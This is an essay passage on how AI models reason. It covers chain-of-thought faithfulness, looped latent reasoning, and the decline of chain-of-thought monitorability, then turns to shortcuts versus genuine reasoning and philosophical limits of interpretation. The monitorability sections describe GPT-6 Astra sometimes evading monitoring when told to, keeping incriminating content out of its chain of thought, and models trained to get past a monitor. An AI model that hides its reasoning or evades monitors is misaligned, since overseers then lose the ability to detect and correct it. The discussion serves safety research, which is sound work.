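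This argument is weaker for harder problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* repeated the swap with grade-school maths. Models trained on unrelated traces kept much of the benefit, but their accuracy fell sharply relative to that of models trained on correct traces as the number of operations in a problem grew. This would fit with the extra positions helping on any problem and meaningful steps mattering when a calculation is long.

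The swapping experiments show that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. They don't show that commercial reasoning models use their text this way, because nobody trained those models mainly on traces from the wrong problems. Millière and Rathkopf cite an analysis of models' internals which found that models extract information from the steps they have written and use it to build the answer. METR's results with clues also suggest this, since the models usually wrote out the steps they needed.

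### Reasoning in a loop

A model can also get past the limit set by its layers without writing anything. It can send its activations back to an earlier layer and process them again, rather than turning an intermediate result into a word and reading that word back in. Researchers call such unwritten steps latent reasoning. Every language model does some, as Claude did when it worked out "spider" before answering "8", but a loop lets a model do much more of it.

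*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion weights and can run one block of layers as many times as its users choose. More repetitions improved its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to about the amount of computation a model with 50 billion weights would use. The researchers suggest that such a model can also capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

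In an example from Millière and Rathkopf, Huginn had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". It produced no text explaining the change. Someone who stopped the model early would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

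It is unclear whether Huginn's repetitions amount to a silent chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for one by translating the model's activations into words after successive repetitions while it did arithmetic. If Huginn worked through a sum as a person would on paper, the intermediate results should have appeared in order. The researchers found little evidence of this, though they note that finer methods might reveal steps theirs missed. Huginn also scored much better on grade-school maths when it wrote out its steps, so repetition alone did not replace written steps in a model of this size.

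The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers. The safety experts it spoke to worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the steps, though they did not necessarily think the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

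### What readers make of the text

Even a faithful chain of thought is useful only if somebody can follow it. Astral Codex Ten notes that some Chinese models mix English and Chinese when they write, and other models develop their own jargon. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps the text readable.

Readability may even conflict with accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the reasoning traces people found easiest to understand led to less accurate answers than less readable ones did. If so, a developer who wants the best score has a reason to accept traces that are harder to read.

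Researchers disagree about how to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that some use human readers and others use a strong AI model as a judge. Each sentence of a text can follow well enough from the last while the text skips a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in. A strong judge may overrate such a text, which can be useless to the person who has to rely on it. Mathematical proofs that call a step "obvious" can have the same problem.

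People can also understand every sentence and still misjudge how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for easy maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on.

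In one question, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the natural choice. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model went on to write about what it should find first.

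Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor taking longer over a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored about 38% on R1's text and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

Levy and colleagues take this striking result as evidence that models use language very differently from people, but the test measures something narrower than understanding an argument. Deleting the sentence about 60 metres changed little because the model could still find the number in the original problem. Readers who chose that sentence had correctly identified what the claim depends on. They were wrong about what would happen if it were removed, which people rarely have to predict about any text.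 The experiment shows that readers can't tell from a chain of thought which words influenced the model, but not that they misread the mathematics. That inability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour.

AI models also have trouble interpreting reasoning text. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison included, so generalising from it would be rash. The chain of thought may have offered plausible reasons for actions that otherwise looked suspicious.

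Reading the reasoning has helped in other tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Whether this helps probably depends on the task and how critically the reader treats the text.

### Why the text is becoming less informative

In July 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes argued that developers should study chains of thought and use them to look for signs of intended misbehaviour. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, described this opportunity as promising but imperfect, and its subtitle called it fragile. Monitorability here means how well a reader can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness,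 much as METR's detector needed only enough information to tell that a clue was responsible.

OpenAI's approach relies on rewarding only the results of reasoning during training, never the reasoning text. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the text. This is the main reason OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users. If users could see it, the company would eventually come under pressure to make it look good.

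Pachocki now writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. The first is that reasoning is now mixed with communication, because current models send messages to people and other AI systems and use tools while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

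Models have also become better at reasoning about and controlling their own chains of thought. Researchers test this by telling a model how to write its reasoning, for example without the word "chromosome" when answering a genetics question. The results in March 2026 were reassuring, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time.

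Six months later, Astra did much better. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports the following success rates for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that leaves a word out of its reasoning when asked is not being deceptive. But a model that can't do this is unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning either. Astra largely can, so we have less reason to assume that its reasoning would reveal a plan.

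Pachocki's remaining reason is that models have become much more capable without writing out their reasoning. This may matter most, because METR found chains of thought reliable specifically when the models needed them. A 2026 model may be able to use a clue without writing anything down, where a 2025 model had to work through it in writing. The text could then become less informative even if the model had no tendency to hide anything.

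OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

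OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined where these changes come from. It measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control their chain of thought, and treated both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could both increase control. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

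The finding about reinforcement learning is surprising because the March study found that one form of it, which rewards answers a computer can check, reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. The effect presumably depends on what the training rewards. Inc. Russia adds that in some of the November tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors, so the link between control and evasion is not settled. It also mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so it would cost a company more to run.

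The decline may be partly reversible. In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model refuses a type of request half the time, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse. Reading the chain of thought removes the whole bit if it always reveals the decision, and none of it if it never hints at the decision.

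Bakker, Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose chains of thought researchers had deliberately made less useful, for instance by training the models to keep them very short or to get them past a monitor. Monitorability improved in every case. In ordinary models, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer. But a reader may be able to predict an answer from a text that doesn't explain it. If a model recalls 5,050 and writes "I will say 5,050", the reader knows what it will output but can't tell whether it recalled the number or added it up.

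## How can an unfamiliar way of reasoning be told apart from a shortcut?

A shortcut is a method that gives right answers on a test by relying on an accidental feature of the test, and fails when that feature is missing. For example, a program that has only stored 5,050 as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the right answer because the test happens to ask about that famous sum. An unfamiliar way of reasoning can look like a shortcut from outside, because an observer sees right answers but can't recognise the working behind them.

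### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only recalls stored replies but always has a sensible one. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block argued that because people can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite, and so is the number in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team with enough time could in principle list all the conversations with sensible replies and store them in a machine. Block suggested that the team might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types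 the next line. After the interrogator's second message, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on for the hour.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches strings of letters, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. So, contrary to the view Block was attacking, sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how a machine produces its behaviour.

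Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without producing its behaviour as people do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes one way of producing sensible replies and leaves open how many other ways would count as intelligent.

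### How large the table would be

A single message of 100 characters, each chosen from a set of 30, could be any of 30^100, or about 5 × 10^147, strings. For an hour-long conversation, Block considered an estimate of 10^1500 possibilities, which allows 10^15 meaningful choices for each of 100 sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a table for 50 exchanges would have about 10^22,278 entries. The estimates differ because they count different things, but each is far greater than the number of particles in the observable universe.

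Another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber, worked out how long such a machine could last. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, supposed that it was as large as the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. That gives N, the number of bits it can store, a value of about 5 × 10^183. He also estimated that conversation carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so t seconds of it can go in roughly 2^(16.7t) different ways. The table is full when this number reaches N, which happens at

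t = log₂ N / 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds.

A universe ten times as wide would raise the limit by only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second multiplies the number of conversations by about 100,000. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if signals also need time to travel through the machine at the speed of light.

Block had already replied to this kind of objection that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. That seems right, but if no such machine can exist, a long and sensible conversation may still be excellent evidence of intelligence in practice. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the laws of physics might rule out the giant table and still allow some other way of faking intelligence. Block suggested one, a much smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as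 a real person who gets bored and rambles.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Somebody might object that if the machine shows only its programmers' intelligence, so does every other program. Block replied that a program that could learn and solve problems by general methods would show intelligence of its own, because nobody would have worked out its answers in advance.

Another objection is that Block had given the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. He answered with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until people learn his method. Block took this to show that, even in the ordinary sense of the word, a performance can seem intelligent when it only echoes someone else's intelligence.

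The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a condition to the view that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly. The system must also do this without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This would exclude the table, but Block pointed out that anyone who adds the condition concedes his main point, because the condition is about how the system works.

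In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) rejects Block's verdict on the machine itself. He argues that people look at the simple program that searches the table when they should consider the table as a whole. If scientists one day wrote a program that worked like a human mind, automatic rules could convert it into a table without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott regards such a table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan.

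His point shows that a table need not be a record of human cleverness. It is less convincing if reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps. Filling in the table would require working out how the original program would respond in every possible conversation, and any reasoning this took would be finished before the first interrogation began. Similarly, someone who looks up a logarithm in a printed table uses the result of a long calculation without performing it.

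Block thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps connected with applying abstract principles, but he admitted he could not say much more about it. Real AI systems are neither giant tables nor Martians, so his argument is hard to apply to them without an account of what the machine lacked.

### Does the method generalise?

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf distinguish an unfamiliar way of reasoning from a shortcut by how general and flexible the method is. On their account, a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would use that procedure. A system that stores a huge list of sums can't, because it has no way to work out a sum that isn't on the list.

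They use this criterion to identify an error they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method must lack generality if it differs from the human one. For example, it would be a mistake to conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't really add because it adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. The quality of this method depends on whether it works on unfamiliar sums, not on how closely it resembles what schools teach.

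A second error, auxiliary oversight, is to treat every failure on a test as proof that the system lacks the ability being tested. Researchers are used to asking whether a good score overstates a model's competence, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers rarely ask whether a bad score understates it. They suspect this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to discourage anthropomorphism, which they don't think an opposite bias corrects.

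A model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as an extra demand in the test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better English and also checked which one the models gave a higher probability. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, and a model can follow a rule without being able to make that judgement, as many people do.

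Comparisons between models and people can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects, as in "the keys that the man by the doors holds are old". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

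A system may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it has to answer. A student who can't solve a problem in their head may solve it on paper, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model did better on hard maths and science questions when they let it write more before answering. Huginn's repetitions had a similar effect without any writing, and changed its answer about the jars and the glow sticks.

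Or one process may interfere with another. A bilingual child can do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere. The small networks that learned to add by rotation went through a similar stage, when the sums they had memorised still caused errors on new ones.

Anyone who wants to defend a model can always blame its failures on auxiliary factors. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring that the additional demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can measure the effect on performance, but whether the demand is independent depends on what the ability is supposed to include, and people who disagree about a model often disagree about that too.

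### People as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they don't think everything has to match them. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea that human abilities can serve as a search template, a description of what to look for first. Someone could still object that human thought is the only sensible standard, because humans are the only beings we are sure can think in language and language models learned from human writing. These reasons support starting with human abilities, but they don't show that all reasoning must resemble ours.

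They add that whether a model has some ability should stay open to evidence. If the definition of memory requires neurons, no experiment could show that a computer has memory. They therefore recommend comparing the algorithms that systems use, regardless of hardware. As researchers learn more about a model's procedures, they may have to revise their categories and could end up with some that fit machines better than people.

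This answers the objection for methods, but less completely for tests. To test analogy, for example, researchers have to decide which problems involve it, and that decision starts from what people call an analogy. If they revise the category, they also need a way to tell whether they have discovered a new form of the ability or are now studying something else. Millière and Rathkopf would judge by how well the revised categories predict and explain what systems do. That standard is sensible, but it gives an answer only after a good deal of research.

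### Scrambled alphabets

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to apply the criterion. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind used strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter has moved two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that this success depended on the familiar alphabet. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how they gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem using a reordered alphabet or symbols such as % and & instead of letters. Suppose the alphabet begins m, t, a, k, r, e. If "mta" changes to "mtr", then "tak" should change to "tae", because the last letter moves forward two places. People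 did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also test counting. To find the letter two places after k, the solver has to locate k in an unfamiliar list and count along it, and language models of the time were bad at counting unless they could run a program to do it. The models may therefore have understood the analogy but miscounted. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They point out that people also have to keep track of the steps but can look back at the alphabet, which may make the counting much easier for them.

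The two readings predict different results. If counting is the trouble, models should also fail when asked which letter comes two places after k, and they should solve the analogies once they have a tool for counting. If models can't see the analogy, help with counting shouldn't make much difference. Their wrong answers would also offer clues. "Tar" has the last letter one place after k, which looks like a miscount. "Tam" would be correct in the ordinary alphabet, which would suggest that the model had gone back to the more familiar order, much as GPT-4 did better with a common cipher than with a rare one.

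Even "tam" would not settle everything. Lewis and Mitchell could say that a method tied to one alphabet is not general, and Webb and colleagues could say that a strong habit interfered with a general method. Lewis and Mitchell also altered problems based on grids of digits and on short stories, and in most cases found the same pattern. This helps their case, because difficulty counting letters is unlikely to explain trouble with a story.

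Whether a method generalises doesn't by itself settle whether it is a shortcut, because no method generalises to everything. People would presumably do worse too if they had to hold the scrambled alphabet in their heads. One first has to say which changes a method should be able to handle, and the two sides disagree about whether those include changes that require more counting. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may solve such puzzles easily, but the same disagreement can arise over any test that models fail.

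### Right grids and unintended rules

Success can be just as hard to interpret. Mitchell and her colleagues studied this problem with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each concern a basic concept, such as inside and outside or horizontal and vertical. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

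The researchers gave the puzzles to people and to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, a Claude model and a Gemini model). The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Everyone had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. When their grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models about 70%. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the concept the puzzle was about.

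In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude stated a rule much like the human one. The rule o3 stated ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, but happened to give the right answer for the new grid. Gemini noticed a pattern in the code numbers that stand for the colours. The pattern fit the examples, but Gemini got the new grid wrong. People looking at the colours could never have found this pattern, because the numbers have nothing to do with the colours.

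Both strange rules are shortcuts, and swapping the colours' code numbers could expose one like Gemini's. If 8 stood for red instead of light blue, a rule based on the size of the numbers would give a different result, while a rule about horizontal lines would not.

Other unintended rules are harder to dismiss. Many rules can fit a handful of examples, and the designer's intention doesn't make one of them more correct than the others. If a model's rule fits all the examples and keeps working on new grids, it would be mechanistic chauvinism to mark the model down because a person had a different rule in mind. A better reason to care which rule a model uses, given by Mitchell, is that people who rely on the model need to predict what it will do in new situations, and this is easier if it uses the same concepts they do. Researchers can test whether shared concepts make a model more predictable.

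The comparison also assumes that the models used the rules they stated. The researchers found that a model's rule almost always described the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the rule and the grid are connected, though a model could also find a grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit it. Mitchell treats such statements as only a first approximation of the mechanism.

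The models did badly when the researchers showed them pictures of the grids instead of numbers. In some cases, though, they stated the intended rule but failed to apply it, for instance because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Counting only correct grids therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning when they worked from numbers and understated it when they worked from pictures.

### The horse and the bouncing circle

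Psychologists who study animals and infants have dealt with these problems for more than a century. Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. People suspected his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away. An official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

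The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by changing the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to watch for tiny changes of expression that showed when he had tapped enough. The questioners made these signals unintentionally, and Hans could still read Pfungst's signals when Pfungst asked the questions himself and tried to suppress them.

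Hans shows why generalisation is not a simple criterion. His method worked for arithmetic, clocks, cards and music, with many different questioners, which is more variety than most tests of AI models include. More sums would not have exposed the method, which was discovered through a change to something that nobody had thought of as part of the question. Face-reading was also a real and fairly general skill. It was a shortcut only because the audience thought they were testing arithmetic, so whether a method is a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure.

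Research on infants shows how long it can take to find the right control. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet show in which a circle tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed the circle up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. When the babies could reach for either the triangle or the square, nearly all chose the helper. To check that babies didn't merely like upward movement, the researchers also ran versions without helping or hindering, and the babies showed no clear preference. Infants as young as six months seemed to prefer those who help others.

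In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top, but never in the other scene. They made new versions in which it bounced at the top, at the bottom or in both places. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, they split evenly. J. K. Hamlin, who had led the original study, replied in 2015 that details of the new films might have hidden the circle's goal from the babies. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment and found no significant preference for the helper.

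Mitchell draws six principles from this tradition. Researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphic bias. Her example is a photograph of a monkey that seems to be smiling, but whose expression signals terror. Researchers should also doubt every hypothesis, including their own, enough to design controls for rival explanations. They should vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, and distinguish performance from competence. Finally, they should analyse failures and publish negative results.

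Few of these habits are common in AI research. Mitchell says a typical study reports a model's accuracy on a set of problems without checking whether the model gives the same answer twice or still succeeds when the problems change slightly. She also thinks reviewers at AI conferences discourage the kind of back-and-forth that followed the puppet show, because they regard repeating and extending earlier work as "incremental". Models also change so quickly that dozens would be replaced during a debate as long as the 17-year one about the puppets.

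### What a control can settle

A control can rule out the explanation it was designed for but leave others untested. The researchers in 2007 ruled out a liking for upward movement, but not a liking for bouncing, which hadn't occurred to them. This limitation is more serious when studying machines than babies. People can guess what might attract a baby, because they were once babies and have known others. Patterns in the code numbers for colours are harder to think of, because people never see the numbers.

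If a model fails after a task is changed, its method depended in some way on what was changed. As the scrambled alphabets show, the method may have been a shortcut, or the change may have made the task harder for an unrelated reason. The best controls change the task without making it harder. For example, swapping the numbers that stand for colours in a puzzle makes it no harder for anyone who uses the colours properly, so it would be hard to blame a lower score on added difficulty.

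Success on enough new problems can rule out plain recall because, much as with Shieber's machine, there can be too many answers to store. There are about 10^40 pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, and a model with a trillion (10^12) weights could store only a tiny fraction of their sums. If it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must have a method that works for sums that weren't in its training data.

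A subtler possibility is that the model works out an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. This is hard to rule out for a question about law or history, where a blend of old answers may be good enough. It doesn't explain correct answers to long addition well, because a blend of remembered sums would give roughly the right total but not the right digits.

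These tests don't reveal which method the model uses. A network could pass the same test by adding twenty-digit numbers through carrying, rotation or some method that nobody has described. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model, which is the most direct way to identify the method and to check whether something unrelated caused a failure. But a recognisable pattern may contribute little to what the network does, so someone who finds a familiar concept there can wrongly conclude that the network relies on it, much as admirers of Clever Hans wrongly concluded that the horse could do arithmetic.

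## Could a machine think in ways that no person could recognise?

Looking inside a network helps only if someone can recognise what is there, as researchers recognised addition by rotation. Some philosophers and AI researchers ask whether a mind could have thoughts that no person could recognise or understand. People might not notice that a machine was thinking, or they might notice but be unable to grasp its thoughts, like a toddler listening to her parents discuss their mortgage. Such a limit might be temporary. Nobody in ancient Rome had the concept of a gene, but a Roman child brought up today would learn it at school. It is therefore much harder to show that no human could ever grasp an idea than to show that nobody can now.

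### Davidson's case against uninterpretable thought

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of thought that is wholly closed to interpretation. His target was the idea that people or creatures might see the world through conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, with nothing in common. In outline, his argument is this:

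1. A system of concepts goes with a language that expresses it, so a wholly alien system would need a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. Sounds or marks are speech only if the speaker has beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that it is raining intends to present herself as believing it.
3. An observer can't credit a speaker with such detailed beliefs without interpreting her words, and can't interpret her words without knowing a good deal about what she believes.
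4. The only way into this circle is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, by the observer's own standards, and to match her sentences with the circumstances in which she accepts them.
5. Any speaker whom the observer manages to interpret will therefore turn out to share most of the observer's beliefs and concepts. If the assumption fails everywhere, the observer has no grounds for saying that the sounds are speech or that there are beliefs behind them.

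Davidson calls the assumption in the fourth step charity, and thinks interpreters have no choice but to make it. In his example, a ketch, which is a two-masted sailing boat, goes past, and your friend calls it a "handsome yawl", which is a slightly different kind of boat. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, she probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. But you can work this out only by assuming that she sees the same boat and believes much the same about it as you do.

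An opponent could try to identify a language without translating it, for example by defining a language as whatever organises or fits experience. Davidson replies that we can only organise something that contains other things, as we organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. To say that an alien language organises particular things, we must credit it with concepts that pick out those things, which makes it much like ours. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so if a language is what fits experience, an alien scheme would be largely true but impossible to translate.

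Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required an account of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of this statement translates the German sentence into English, so nobody could write that half for a language that can't be translated.

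Davidson also considers whether we could recognise an alien language indirectly. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might say so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had translated him correctly.

Davidson allows that translation can fail in places. One language may have a word that no word or phrase in another matches, and people can identify the gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it. Similarly, a language model writes in human languages and solves problems that people set, so if it finds a correct answer by steps that nobody can follow, interpretation has failed only in part. Davidson's argument counts most heavily against the idea of a thinking machine whose tasks, answers and words all meant nothing to us.

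Davidson concludes only that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. Someone could accept this and still think that such concepts might exist unnoticed, though Davidson would answer that the phrase "such concepts" then has no clear meaning. His argument also concerns beliefs and language, so it may not apply to a system that gets from information to a conclusion through intermediate steps without having anything like a sentence it accepts as true.

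### People who never get past nine

Thomas Nagel took the opposite view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that Nagel wanted to refute the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive of. Nagel had in mind things that people with minds like ours could never conceive of, whatever they saw or learned. Snow is not an example, because someone who has never seen it may be unable to conceive of it now but could acquire the idea by seeing some.

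Nagel asks us to consider people whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old. We can understand truths that they can't, for example in mathematics. Beings might exist whose minds surpass ours by as much as ours surpass theirs, and those beings might understand truths that we never could. We can't give an example of such a truth, but the people in Nagel's comparison couldn't give an example of a truth beyond their understanding either.

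Edward finds Nagel's reply to Davidson incomplete. Nagel explains why most of us believe that reality could extend beyond what we can conceive, but Davidson knew that he was departing from common sense and gave reasons. Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why it is natural to believe in free will.

Edward then offers an example that may reconcile Davidson's claim that we can translate every truth with Nagel's claim that some truths are beyond us. A child who can play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The adults explain, using the board, how the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. She has all the concepts in the explanation, such as king and move, but she can't follow it, and tests suggest that she never will. Similarly, superior beings could state truths that translate word for word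 into English but that no human could understand.

The child's difficulty comes from how the concepts combine, so a person who can't understand a machine isn't necessarily missing a concept. The child can also tell that the adults are thinking, and can watch the checkmate happen if the adults play it out. The people in Nagel's comparison could likewise see adults design bridges that stay up. In both cases, people can recognise thought they can't follow, as long as it has results they can understand.

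### Questions that a mind cannot answer

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, traces the limits of human understanding to the fact that our mental abilities, like our muscles, are products of nature. We have no more reason to expect any one kind of mind to understand everything than to expect every animal to fly. Freire and colleagues mention a related idea from Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species encounters its surroundings through its own ways of perceiving and acting.

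McGinn calls a question a problem for a kind of creature if the creature can in principle answer it, and a mystery if it cannot. A mystery can concern something ordinary. McGinn imagines intelligent beings who can think of gaps between objects but not inside them, and who wonder how an object can be squeezed into a smaller space. If the only correct answer is that the object's atoms have empty space between them, these beings will never find it. Compression will seem to them a deep philosophical puzzle, although it is fairly simple science for us. In principle, two kinds of creature could each find the other's mysteries easy.

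He distinguishes being closed to an answer from being biased against it. A person learning a language that the human language faculty is unsuited to might still master it slowly by working out its rules as a scientist would, so that another ability made up for the bias. A creature is closed to an answer when none of its abilities can reach it. Closure can result from a bias, as with the beings who can't imagine gaps inside objects, or from complexity alone, which is closer to the problem Edward's chess player has.

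Centuries of failure on a question could mean that we can never answer it, or that we are badly suited to it but will eventually succeed, and it is hard for us to tell which. McGinn believes that people will never solve the problem of how the brain produces consciousness, but he admits that his general hypothesis can't have the usual kind of proof and asks readers only to take it seriously. We know what his imaginary beings are missing because we have the concept they lack. Nobody can check our own limits in that way now, though a machine might eventually be able to.

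### Why aliens might count as we do

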